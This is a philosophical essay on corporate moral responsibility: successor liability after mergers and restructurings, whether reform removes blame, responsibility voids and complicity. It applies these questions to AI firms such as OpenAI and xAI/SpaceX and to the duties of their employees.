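American courts once treated a company's dissolution like a person's death, which ended any prosecution. According to Diamantis, they now hold that criminal liability survives every kind of reorganisation and passes to all the resulting companies, though he finds the law on spin-offs less clear. New owners, new managers and better safeguards do not affect a company's guilt, although prosecutors may be more lenient because of them. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* describes one example, in which the Justice Department told Halliburton that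 buying a company would not by itself make it liable for that company's past bribery, as long as it promptly found and reported any misconduct.

Jennings explains in *The Market for Corporate Criminals* why buyers worry more about inheriting a company's crimes than its debts. A buyer can estimate the debts and make the seller cover them under the contract, but criminal punishment is harder to predict, may be ruinous, and is something the buyer can't pass back to the seller. That risk may discourage sales, including sales to buyers who would run the business more safely.

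These rules, like others about who has to pay, are weak evidence about blame. The merger rule mainly ensures that people with claims can still collect from someone.

### Following the fault that led to the crime

Diamantis thinks punishing every successor is unjust, because it may punish one company for another's crime. He proposes that a company today is the same as a past corporate criminal if and only if it still has the feature that led to the crime. A jury would first identify this feature, which he calls the "criminal essence". It might be a gap in the company's compliance programme or a culture that rewards meeting targets by any means. The jury would then ask whether any company today has inherited it.

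In the example of the AI firm, executives paid bonuses for meeting release dates although they knew that staff were skipping safety tests. Replacing every manager would probably not make it a new company, because research on organisations suggests that newcomers adapt to the existing culture. If the firm split its hospital business from its other products and both halves kept the bonuses, both would be guilty. If it merged with a careful competitor and adopted that competitor's rules in place of its own, the merged firm would be innocent.

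Diamantis supports this proposal with psychological experiments. In one, people read about a school in Nazi Germany that taught Nazi ideology. They were more likely to think it had lost its identity if it later switched to ordinary subjects. But this may reflect a loose way of talking. People call a friend who has given up drinking "a different man" and still expect him to repay money he borrowed last year.

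The proposal also has odd results if it is literally about identity. Suppose a firm evades tax because of weak accounting controls and pollutes a river because of its bonus scheme, and then fixes only the accounting. It is now the same company as the polluter but not the same as the tax evader, though one company did both. Diamantis could say that two overlapping companies existed all along, but one bonus scheme is a weak reason to believe in an extra company. Or suppose a guilty firm's sales director moves to an innocent competitor and introduces the same bonus scheme there. This provides the causal link Diamantis requires between the old feature and the new one, so the competitor seems to become the guilty firm.

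It is simpler to treat the proposal as a rule about when to punish a company. Its main attraction is then that it gives companies a reason to find and fix their own faults. Diamantis admits that it also weakens deterrence, because a company may commit a crime, keep the profit and reform before anyone catches it. He suggests raising the penalties to compensate. If a crime earns $100 million and the firm has a 50% chance of being convicted before it reforms, the fine must be more than $200 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. If the chance is 10%, the fine must be more than $1 billion, which the firm may not have.

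He also considers a company that plans the manoeuvre in advance. He answers that the manoeuvre could work only once, since a company that has really reformed won't repeat it and one that hasn't is still liable. This answer is reassuring about petty fraud but much less so about a frontier AI firm, which might gain a lasting lead from one reckless release or kill a great many people with it.

Finally, some crimes would go unpunished, because a company can commit a crime even when none of its staff has. Diamantis thinks this is tolerable, since punishing a company mostly hurts innocent shareholders and employees. But that is a reason to be wary of punishing any company, including one that has not reformed.

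### Whether reform removes blame

Khoury agrees with much of this but doesn't think blame depends on identity. He imagines a terrorist group that carries out an attack and is split in two in the chaos that follows. Each half thinks the other is dead, keeps the group's structure and goals, and still endorses the attack. If only one half had survived, it would clearly be to blame. The other half's survival can't change that, so both are to blame, even though they are different groups. A group can therefore be to blame for an attack without being the same group that carried it out.

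Khoury also imagines a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests, much as Volkswagen did. Fifty years later, it has changed the structure and policies that led to the fraud, apologised sincerely, compensated its victims and become the industry's environmental leader. Khoury thinks it is the same company but deserves less blame than it did fifty years earlier.

Khoury argues that blame for a past act depends on how far the agent still has the beliefs, desires and other attitudes that led to it, so blame can fade gradually. Identity usually requires much less, because an agent can remain the same agent through an unbroken chain of small changes. Khoury points out that a group with the attitudes of the SS could turn, step by step, into a group with the attitudes of Oxfam. Khoury and Matheson make a similar argument about people in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*. If identity were enough to preserve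 blame, someone could remain fully to blame for an act even after losing everything distinctive about the mind behind it.

Many people think that once someone is to blame, they always are. They can accept that it would be harsh to keep criticising the reformed carmaker, but say this is because it has already answered for what it did. Khoury considers the same explanation in the case of a reformed murderer, and thinks a better one is that the murderer now deserves less blame. It is hard to decide between these explanations in the carmaker's case, because the carmaker apologised and paid compensation as well as changing its attitude.

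Suppose instead the carmaker stops cheating only because it switches to electric cars, which have no exhaust to test, and it never apologises. It seems no less to blame than before. Khoury can explain this, since the company may still be willing to deceive regulators when that is profitable and have no occasion to. But suppose the old managers then retire, and their successors happen to be honest and have never heard of the fraud. On Khoury's account the company is no longer to blame, though nobody has done anything to earn this. I suspect many people would want the company at least to find out what it did and admit it.

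That reaction is compatible with Khoury's account if the company owes its victims an admission of the fraud whether or not it is still to blame. His account also seems right that appointing a new chief executive does not reduce a company's blame if the policies and habits that led to the wrong continue. If the new leaders discover the old fraud and hide it, the company does a new wrong, for which it is fully to blame.

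### What a reformed company still owes

Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person can be complicit in a past act, open to criticism for it or liable for it even if they are not the same agent who performed it. He models a person's responsibility for their own past on the ways one person can be responsible for what another did. If he is right about people, a company could likewise owe compensation for a past act even if it would be wrong to blame the company.

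Responsibility might survive these changes for at least two good reasons. One is that the company still has what it gained from the wrongdoing. If a man inherits a stolen bicycle, he has to give it back when the owner turns up, though he did nothing wrong. A carmaker that grew large by cheating has profits, factories and customers that it would not otherwise have, however honest its present managers are.

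The other reason is that the danger may continue. If a chemical company buried leaking drums beside a reservoir in 1980, it must deal with them now, even if everyone responsible has died. An AI firm whose old models are still running on its servers is in the same position. New leaders who leave a known weakness in those models are imposing a risk themselves, so the firm's present duty not to endanger the public applies whether or not it inherited any duty from the time before they took over.

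Diamantis leaves room for obligations to compensate victims, because his proposal concerns only punishment and he says that compensation requires a different approach. Khoury quotes the philosopher Janna Thompson, who says that organised groups ought to make recompense for their wrongs, and that their responsibilities seem to last as long as they do. Khoury takes her to mean that their blame lasts too, and rejects this. But one can accept her view of recompense and still agree with him about blame.

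### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a profit-making arm that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 this arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The change gave investors a more ordinary claim on the profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept formal control through its power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters.

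OpenAI is still the same company by almost every test. It kept its staff, models, chief executive and stated mission. Only the registration test leaves any doubt, because the for-profit arm took a new legal form.

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, restructured four months later, and the shooting took place four months after that. If OpenAI was wrong not to tell the police, it is clearly still the company that made that decision. The restructuring would reduce its blame only if it had also changed how the company judges such threats, and a change of shareholders is not evidence that it did.

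### xAI and SpaceX

The combination of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX, is less straightforward. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, xAI acquired the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company on 2 February 2026. Because the companies were already under common control, SpaceX rewrote its past accounts to include the results of xAI and X. This is an accounting convention and does not show that SpaceX was building chatbots in 2024.

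xAI had billions of dollars of debt when SpaceX bought it, and regulators were increasingly scrutinising it because its chatbot, Grok, had spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Who would have to pay for any harm depends partly on whether xAI still exists as a separate company. If it does, its liabilities normally stay with it, but if it has merged into SpaceX, SpaceX takes them on.

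Public statements don't make clear whether xAI is still a separate company. In May, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). In July, xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). But in August, Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) still described xAI as a subsidiary. The Jerusalem Post reported that it was unclear whether regulators could bar all of SpaceX from a market because of Grok's images, or only xAI.

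SpaceX has set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The disputes it disclosed concern privacy, patents and Grok's images. The sum does not show that anyone was at fault. It also does not show which company is liable, because a parent's accounts normally include its subsidiaries' losses.

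Moral blame doesn't depend on whether xAI is registered as a separate company. If xAI was at fault over Grok's images, the team that builds Grok still bears that fault within SpaceX, unless the way it decides what to release has changed. That doesn't make SpaceX's rocket business guilty. If Musk made the important decisions at xAI himself, the merger may have changed little, because SpaceX told investors that he would control the election of its board.

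Many of xAI's senior people have left, however. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a shareholder group's complaint that SpaceX's filing did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the deal. We can learn little about blame from the departures alone, because a company may lose the people who pushed for a reckless release or the ones who argued against it.

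### Whether old safety promises bind the new company

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Their departure did not cancel the promise, because OpenAI had made it as a company. Other people may also have relied on it, for example by taking jobs there.

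A change in the company itself is harder to deal with. In 2018, before it had a profit-making arm, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and start helping. OpenAI Group now has the staff and the models, so the promise is worth little unless it binds OpenAI Group. Holding OpenAI Group to the promise seems fair, since it took over the trust and talent that the promise helped to attract. Even if only the Foundation were bound, it would still have to use its power over the board to make sure OpenAI Group complied.

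xAI was among the companies that promised, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. SpaceX made no such promise. A merger passes on contracts, but a voluntary pledge of this kind is probably not a contract, so SpaceX might be legally free to ignore it. Morally, SpaceX took over the models that the promise was about. If it doesn't accept the promise, it should at least say so openly, so that governments and the public can stop relying on it.

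A company may also withdraw its own promise, such as a pledge to pause, and a successor can hardly be more tightly bound than the company that made it. But part of the Seoul promise only restates duties that any developer already has. If a model's risks are unjustifiably high, SpaceX must not release it, whatever xAI signed. Many legal duties likewise apply to whoever develops the models now. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists such laws in the European Union, California and New York among the regulatory risks that SpaceX described for xAI. An inherited promise matters only where it went further than the developer's existing duties, for example by fixing a particular limit or date.

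### Restructuring in order to escape blame

If restructuring can end a company's responsibility, guilty companies have a reason to restructure. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, faced prosecution after its staff shredded Enron documents. According to one account that Diamantis cites, the firm tried to persuade the government to let it turn its Houston office into a separate firm, so that prosecutors could charge Houston alone. The government refused. Manville, a maker of asbestos products, moved its other businesses into separate companies when it already faced mass claims.

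The registration test is the easiest to exploit, since registering a new company costs very little. A purpose test is nearly as easy, because a board can rewrite a mission statement in an afternoon. Under a test based on staff, a company can dismiss a few managers and announce a fresh start. The decision-structure test is better, since a company has to change how it actually makes decisions, but it could do that without fixing what went wrong. Diamantis's test and Khoury's are the hardest to exploit, because the company has to get rid of the fault or the attitudes behind the wrong. Under both, it would matter whether only Andersen's Houston office had a habit of shredding documents or the whole firm did.

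Outsiders find it as hard to tell whether a company has really reformed or only made a show of it as to tell remorse from public relations, so it would be sensible to make the company prove that it has reformed.

Companies can also restructure before anything goes wrong. An AI firm might put its most dangerous experiments into a subsidiary with almost no money, so that victims of a disaster would have nobody worth suing. Tests of identity over time don't help here, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person from the start. But setting it up is the parent's own act. If the parent does this to avoid paying for a risk it has chosen and expects to profit from, the parent is imposing that risk. It has also made the risk harder to justify, by ensuring that nobody could compensate the victims.

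Companies would have less reason to restructure after a disaster if the duty to compensate passed to whichever company now held the money. A company that reformed could then shed its blame, as Khoury thinks it should, but it would gain nothing financially from a sham reform. Buyers could estimate what they would owe and pay less for the business, which they can't easily do with the threat of punishment that worries Jennings.

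## Whether blaming the company adds to blaming its people

When a company reforms or splits up, the people who made its decisions are usually still around to blame. If they already deserve all the blame, it matters little whether the company deserves some too. Pettit thinks they sometimes don't deserve all of it, because everyone involved can have a good excuse while the company has none. A responsibility shortfall occurs when individuals deserve less blame than the group's wrong warrants. Philosophers call the extreme case, in which no individual deserves any blame, a responsibility void.

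### Excuses that the company may lack

Pettit has three excuses in mind. People may not know, through no fault of their own, what their separate actions will lead to. They may know but be unable to make a difference. Or they may be under so much pressure that it would be unfair to expect them to refuse.

Suppose an AI firm releases a model that helps someone poison a town's water. A tester had found that the model could provide a lot of information about poisons, but she could not have known that another team had removed its filter. The engineer who published the model knew the filter had been removed, but a colleague would have published it if he hadn't. The junior manager who signed the form had objected, and signed only because he would otherwise have lost his job and visa. The firm could have put the facts together and stopped the release, and nobody was threatening it. If only individuals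 can be to blame, it may seem that nobody is to blame for the poisoning.

Ignorance is often a complete excuse, but pressure usually comes from someone, who may then be to blame for applying it. The weakest excuse is that one's action made no difference. List considers a majority vote with a wide margin, where no single voter could have changed the result. It would be absurd if this excused all of them, and he mentions a better test, on which people contribute to a result if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce it. If a board of nine votes seven to two for a release, any five yes votes would have been enough. Each yes vote is a necessary part of some group of five, so everyone who voted yes contributed.

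### Whether the release committee has an excuse

Pettit's best-known example of a void is a discursive dilemma like the one in the release committee. A, B and C each think the model fails a different requirement, but the committee's rules still require release. If the model does harm, all three can truthfully say they opposed releasing it.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call conclusions like Pettit's "too quick". In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if she is a minimally autonomous agent, helped to cause the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

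Each committee member seems to meet these conditions. A voted that the safeguards work, and that question passed two to one, so the firm would not have released the model if she had voted no. B and C could each have stopped the release in the same way. A didn't know how the others would vote, but she could still have made release less likely. If B and C had tossed a coin on every question, A's actual votes would have left a 14% chance of release, and voting no on all three would have cut this to under 2%. In a 2011 article, the two philosophers concluded that members of such a committee are responsible for its decision, provided that voting against one's own opinion is an acceptable option.

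That condition is doubtful here. The firm asks the members about the safeguards because it needs to know, and a member who gives a false answer to get the result she wants makes its safety records useless. But A could have voted honestly and then said the release was a mistake. People who lose a vote should often accept it quietly, but A had reason to think she was in the majority. The totals showed that someone else had voted no on the safeguards, and anyone who thinks the safeguards don't work must oppose release. So at least two of the three were against it, and any of them could have worked this out and asked the committee to reconsider.

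Their excuse is better if they never see the totals, perhaps because software counts the votes and publishes the model automatically. The fault may then lie in the procedure. Whoever adopted or kept it is to blame if they could have foreseen the problem and had a reasonable alternative. Pettit's straw-vote procedure was such an alternative, since it would have exposed the conflict. The problem is harder to foresee, because most people have never heard of the discursive dilemma. But this excuse weakens as the committee judges more models. If such a conflict arises about a fifth of the time, there is about a 90% chance that a committee has met one by the time it has judged ten models.

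Frank Hindriks criticizes the argument differently in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation* (2009). He thinks that results about voting don't establish a void, because whether a member is to blame depends partly on how well they assessed the reasons for and against the decision. Suppose the model does harm because its safeguards fail. B was right about the safeguards, and A and C were wrong. If A and C were careless, they are to blame for a mistake that led to the release, even though both opposed it on other grounds. If they judged carefully from good evidence, they have an excuse, but the firm seems to have the same one, since it relied on their judgments. In both cases, the members' blame doesn't seem to fall short of the firm's.

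A shortfall exists only if the firm could have done better even though nobody in it could reasonably have been expected to. The discursive dilemma does not show that this ever happens.

### When nobody could have done better

Braham and van Hees do think that voids are possible. They imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at Grand Central Station or at Café Central. Each place is equally likely, and they choose different ones. Neither is responsible for missing the other, because the other choice would have been just as likely to fail, though they may be to blame for the earlier mistake of forgetting to settle on a place. The release committee is different. A no vote on any question can never make release more likely, so each member always has a way to reduce the chance of it.

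A company can be in the same position as the friends. Suppose one team at a medical AI firm records drug doses in milligrams. Another team, unaware of the first, builds software that reads them as micrograms, and a patient dies of an underdose. Neither team had any reason to prefer one unit, so neither could have made a mismatch less likely, but the firm could have done so by setting a standard.

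Their main result is that a group without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows members to be responsible for different features of the outcome, which they call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee is split among Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice study social choice, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. On their account, a member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and a member who voted for Charlie is responsible only for its hiring a man. Similarly, A and C are responsible for the release committee's finding that the safeguards work, and B is not.

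Fragmentation is a much less serious problem than a void, because it leaves plenty of people to blame. But critics who want someone to answer for a whole decision may not find any one person who can, which is a practical reason to address the company.

### Garrett's denial that anything is left over

Many people would say that somebody at the medical firm should have set a standard for doses. Garrett, in *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility*, would agree. He accepts that companies are moral agents, but thinks that no corporate blame is left over once individuals have theirs. His argument is roughly:

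1. A company's decision structure allows us to redescribe some of its people's acts as acts of the company.
2. We can also redescribe the company's acts as acts of its people.
3. So the company's knowledge and its ability to do otherwise cannot exceed those of its people taken collectively.
4. So the company cannot deserve blame that its people do not also deserve.

One of his examples is the DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris in March 1974 because of a defective door. Inspectors' stamps in the records of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, falsely indicated that the doors had been modified. French blamed lax inspection procedures and said that the individuals' responsibilities did not "add up to" responsibility for the crash. Garrett replies that managers set up those procedures and passed them on. The company had also agreed to get the planes into service for Turkish Airlines within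 twelve weeks instead of the usual two years or so, so it would not be surprising if managers had skipped a check.

Garrett thinks that such managers typically share a weakness of will. They have consciences, but they also want status and security, and a conscience is easy to ignore when no colleague mentions the problem. Faults like these do little damage in most people's lives, but in a large organisation with powerful technology they can combine to cause harm so terrible that one would expect someone wicked to be responsible. Garrett thinks this explains why there seems to be a shortfall when there is none.

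Garrett makes a similar argument about policies that develop gradually. Werhane argued that AT&T's discrimination against women and minorities before 1973 could have resulted from many small decisions, each of them blameless. Garrett answers that such a practice becomes more obviously unjust the longer it lasts, so later managers are to blame for not challenging it, even if they didn't start it.

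Garrett is probably right about many real cases, and his explanation is a useful warning against declaring a void too soon. His argument is weakest where it relies on the phrase "taken collectively". The two teams at the medical firm could collectively have agreed on a unit, but neither could have done so alone, since neither knew about the other. An ability they had only collectively is a poor reason to blame any of them individually.

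Garrett would then look for a superior who should have prevented the mistake. If there was none, he thinks it is impossible to see how the company could have been expected to prevent it, and blaming the company is like scapegoating it. But a company can be expected to give somebody that responsibility, as P&O should have done with safety. Perhaps one of P&O's directors ought to have noticed that nobody was responsible for safety. Garrett's argument requires that somebody ought to have noticed in every such case, and he doesn't show this. He says his strategy is to show that each argument for leftover corporate blame is "not proven".

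List would reject Garrett's second premise. He imagines that an agent takes over the work of someone's cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The person's actions would still be hers, not the agent's. In the same way, he thinks, a company's act is not an act of its members, though they may be responsible for the parts they played. This shows at most that there are two sets of acts to assess, not that the company can be at fault when none of its people are.

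### Whether blame adds up to a fixed total

Blaming one party for a disaster need not reduce the blame on others. If three people push a man off a bridge, each of them is a murderer, and finding a fourth culprit wouldn't make the others any less guilty. Debts work differently, because if three people owe a victim $3 million between them and one pays it all, the victim can't collect from the others. Talk of blame "adding up" can mislead because it suggests that each disaster comes with a fixed amount of blame to be shared out like a debt.

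The size of the harm doesn't determine the total blame either. List describes a freak stampede in which people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. The harm is great, but no blame is unaccounted for. So we can't show that some blame is missing by subtracting the individuals' blame from the harm. We first have to show that the company did wrong, and then ask whether its people's faults account for that wrong.

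So shortfalls can't prove that companies are moral agents. List himself points out that even if individualism about responsibility leaves undesirable gaps, it doesn't follow that groups can be responsible. Some wrongs that we would like to blame on someone may just be bad luck. Pettit's argument about excuses works only for someone who has another reason to think that companies can do wrong.

When nobody is to blame, there may still be responsibility of another kind. Stephanie Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes moral responsibility from causal and prospective responsibility. Even if nobody is to blame for the mistake about doses, someone at the firm now has to make sure it doesn't happen again.

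### Organising so that nobody answers

Pettit also argues that if we never held companies responsible, people who wanted to do something harmful would have an incentive to form an organisation in which everyone had an excuse. The founders of an AI firm, for instance, might make sure that no team saw enough test results to worry, and let software approve each release.

But people who set up an organisation to escape blame know what they are doing and are to blame for it. The argument is stronger when nobody planned the arrangement. Firms that happen to divide up knowledge in this way may release products faster and attract more investment, and other firms may copy them without noticing why those firms are faster. Blaming the company then gives its current leaders a reason to look for the fault, even if they didn't create it.

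Even so, this argument is about whether holding companies responsible is useful, and blame can be useful without being deserved. Pettit can accept this, because he argues separately that companies are fit to bear responsibility, and uses incentives to explain why we should hold them to it. List suggests that governments could also act in advance, by licensing powerful organisations only if they can show they are fit to be held responsible. If the company that ran the Herald was unfit, he says, the government should never have let it run ferries. Such a licence would guarantee that there was someone to blame after a disaster.

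### Whether the company becomes a shield

Some critics worry that blaming a company protects the people at the top. An executive can blame the company's culture, apologise on the company's behalf and settle the case with shareholders' money. Prosecutors may also find it easier to negotiate a fine with the company than to prove what each executive knew.

One reply is to blame both the company and its executives. Blame has no fixed total, so blaming the company doesn't reduce the executives' blame. French and Werhane think that when a company is to blame, some of its people usually are too. The courts in the New York Central case fined both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager.

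This answers the worry about what executives deserve but not the practical worry, because investigators' time and the public's attention are limited even if blame isn't. But blaming individuals can also shield the company. The AI firm that paid bonuses for meeting release dates could dismiss the product manager who skipped the safety test, announce that it had dealt with the problem and go on paying the bonuses. It would be a mistake to concentrate on the company if a few executives knowingly took a risk, or on the last person involved if many people did what the firm rewarded.

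### Who bears the penalty

A company can't go to prison, and the cost of a fine falls on its shareholders and perhaps its employees, most of whom did nothing wrong. Hasnas (2012) considers the practical consequences of holding companies morally responsible and concludes that doing so is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance.

A common reply is that punishing people also hurts the innocent. When a father goes to prison, his children suffer, but this doesn't show that he was blameless or that the court was wrong to convict him. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the father suffers too. If a company feels nothing, all the suffering its punishment causes falls on people, many of whom may be blameless.

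Garrett defends making present members pay even when some of those at fault have left. He argues that by joining the company they took the risk of inheriting its unpaid moral debts, and that the case for making them pay is stronger if they have benefited from what their predecessors did. He suggests the money might come from their shares or salaries. Making members pay is reasonable for investors, who can sell their shares and normally can't lose more than they paid, but it is much harsher on a cleaner who needed the job and had no way of learning about the company's past. His argument also supports compensation better than punishment, since he says these members are not to blame for what their predecessors did.

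The objection applies mainly to penalties. One can blame a company without fining it or dismissing anyone, as Australia's prime minister did when he criticised OpenAI over the Medicare breach. Public blame can still drive away customers and so lead to staff losing their jobs, but losing customers who no longer trust the company is not a punishment.

Some penalties also protect the public. List mentions restrictions on what a company may do. If a regulator bars an AI firm from releasing models until it has fixed its testing, the firm's staff and investors may lose as much as they would from a fine. But the public is safer in the meantime, and the loss ends when the firm fixes the problem. We take away a dangerous driver's licence for similar reasons, even when his family depends on the car.

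## What the company's duty requires of its members

Someone who works at a dangerous company has to decide what to do before there is any harm to blame anyone for. If an AI firm has a duty not to endanger the public, that duty settles what the firm must do, but not what its receptionist or chief executive must do. The duty to withhold an unsafe model can't simply pass to every employee, because most of them have no power to withhold it. But the firm can comply only if some of its people act, so its duty must affect what they ought to do.

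### Using one's role

In *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate*, Collins argues that a company's duty always implies duties for its members. Members should use their roles to get the company to assign jobs so that it would probably do its duty if enough people did theirs. Each member should then do their own job with the aim of helping the company do its duty. At P&O, anyone with a say in how the company organised its work should have pressed it to put someone in charge of safety. If it had, that person should have set up a check on the bow doors, and the crew should have carried it out.

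The company's duty requires members to act only where this is possible and appropriate, so people whose roles give them more power have to do more. Collins's example is an employee who reads meters for an energy company and can't set its emissions policy, but can tell her colleagues and manager what she thinks of it. Collins also counts shareholders as members, partly because their votes feed into the company's decisions, and thinks they should vote for directors who care about the climate.

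This is a broad idea of membership. Strudler denied that an electrician at Volkswagen belonged to any group that committed the emissions fraud. He and Collins can both be right about the electrician, because someone can have a duty to speak up about what they know without sharing the guilt for a fraud they never heard of.

Collins applies her account to climate change, where it is hard to show that one person's choices matter. She discusses an example, which goes back to Derek Parfit, in which ten thousand men in a desert are painfully thirsty. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among the men. One extra pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. One person's emissions may be like that pint, but a large oil company's are not. Collins cites an estimate that Saudi Aramco emitted the equivalent of 1.55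 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010, as much as about 52 million people emitting 30 tonnes each.

Collins gives two reasons why an employee who makes no real difference to the climate may still make one to her company. First, what she does in her role is part of what the company does, so when a meter reader reads a meter, the company reads it. Second, one person among 35,000 employees is more likely to affect the company's decisions than one person among billions is to affect the climate.

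The first reason shows less than it seems to, because a shareholder who votes for a greener board and loses has changed how the company voted, but not what it emits. The second reason is better, though the chance may still be tiny. Collins answers that a difference is significant if it is better than any other the person could make in her role. A shareholder can use this standard to decide how to vote, since neither vote requires a greater sacrifice, but it isn't enough for an employee deciding whether to risk her career by objecting.

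How much a member should do to keep the company from endangering the public depends partly on the size of the danger. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and a researcher's objection has one chance in a thousand of stopping the release. Objecting would save ten lives on average, so she should accept a good deal of trouble to do it, even though she will almost certainly fail.

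Collins says that members use their roles only when they do something the role permits, and do it because the role permits it. Resigning, leaking documents and tricking the company into behaving well don't count as using a role. Members may have duties to do these things, but only as private individuals. However, a company can change what its roles permit. If its rules let any employee take a safety concern to a regulator, reporting such concerns becomes part of every employee's role.

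### What different people at an AI firm should do

Pettit distinguishes the designers who set up a group, the members who belong to it, and the enactors who carry out its acts or fail to stop them. One person can be all three, such as a founder who still runs the firm and approves its releases.

Founders are the main designers of a company's procedures. They decide who can stop a release and whether bad news reaches that person, so their most important duty is to get those procedures right. This includes giving someone the power to overrule the founders. The duty continues after the company is running, because a founder can usually still change procedures that work badly.

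Directors also have some of a designer's power. They can abolish a bonus scheme that rewards haste or give the safety team a direct line to the board. They are also enactors, because they may fail to stop a release they could have stopped. If they hear that the chief executive has overruled the safety staff, as Florida's civil suit alleges Altman did, they should find out why and be ready to replace him.

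Safety researchers supply much of what the firm knows about its products. They should report what they found and what they didn't test, and raise serious objections with someone who can act on them. In the nerve agent example, the chemistry team should have asked how well the filter worked before telling the release manager that it saw no reason for delay. A researcher should also refuse to certify a test she hasn't finished, because other people will rely on her signature.

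The engineer who publishes the model is the clearest example of an enactor. If she refuses, her manager has to find someone else and explain why, which gives a second person a reason to reconsider. But she shouldn't refuse every time she disagrees with a decision. The committee may have seen evidence that she hasn't, and no firm could work if every employee had a veto. Refusal is easier to justify if the firm has broken its own safety rules, or if the danger is grave and nobody has answered her objections.

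Most support staff can do little about a release beyond passing on what they notice and refusing to help hide it, but some have more power than their job titles suggest. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter, quoted by The Hill, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be at fault. Company lawyers draft such agreements, and one who insisted on an exception for safety concerns might do more for the public than a junior researcher could.

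According to the same letter, without effective government oversight of companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". This is a good reason to report a serious danger outside the company when reporting it inside has failed. But a researcher who published the details of how a model helps people make nerve agents would spread the danger herself, so she should normally go to a regulator that can act without publishing those details.

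### Whether taking part makes someone complicit

An employee who did none of these things might say that doing them would have made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this is a poor defence. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen probably killed about 35,000 civilians in one night, and 999 planes would have killed just as many. So every crewman could say that his own flight made no difference.

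Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the other participants do, regardless of how much difference they make themselves. Atenasio (2018) explains in *Co-responsibility for Individualists* that taking part intentionally requires a person to understand that the project needs other people's participation and to see their own act as furthering it. A researcher who knowingly helps train a recklessly dangerous model would therefore be complicit, even if a colleague would otherwise have done her work.

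The principle may spread guilt too widely. Levine applies it to someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people, even if the buyer had no reason to know about the negligence. That would include many people with pensions. It might also include a payroll clerk at an AI firm who knows her work helps the firm build its models.

Kutz can reply that taking part is only a threshold. He says in *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2000) that anyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, but that the right response depends on the person's position and relation to the victims. Levine, for instance, thinks that nobody should accuse each crewman of homicide, but that the crewmen owe regret and self-scrutiny. This makes the guilt milder but no less widespread. If the payroll clerk owes only some unease about her employer, we say very little by calling her complicit.

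Atenasio's deeper objection is that an intention to contribute makes someone answerable for her own contribution, but not, without a further reason, for what everyone else did. A civilian who helps to run an extermination camp is guilty of helping murderers, but Kutz has to explain why she is also answerable for the murders themselves. Atenasio thinks the further reason is authorisation. People are to blame for what others do on their behalf if they authorised it, either expressly or by joining a common plan and contributing enough to it. If four bank robbers all know that their plan includes shooting a guard, the getaway driver is answerable for the shooting.

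This seems to set a better limit. Directors who approve a strategy of releasing models before rivals do, regardless of test results, have authorised the reckless releases that follow. Senior researchers who helped to plan the strategy have perhaps authorised them too, but the payroll clerk has not.

Dresden also doesn't show that people can be complicit without contributing. By the test List mentions, each plane contributed if it was a necessary part of some group of planes just large enough to start the firestorm. The legal philosopher John Gardner similarly thinks that accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoers do. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that an accomplice need only do something that could have contributed. A lookout at a burglary is an accomplice even if nobody comes by. That seems right, and it also covers an engineer who agrees to publish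 a reckless model if her colleague refuses, even if he doesn't refuse.

### Whether a safety researcher should stay

Suppose a safety researcher concludes that her firm is imposing an unjustified risk on the public, and the firm is going ahead despite her objection. Collins's account of membership duties doesn't determine whether she should resign, because it covers only what she does within her job.

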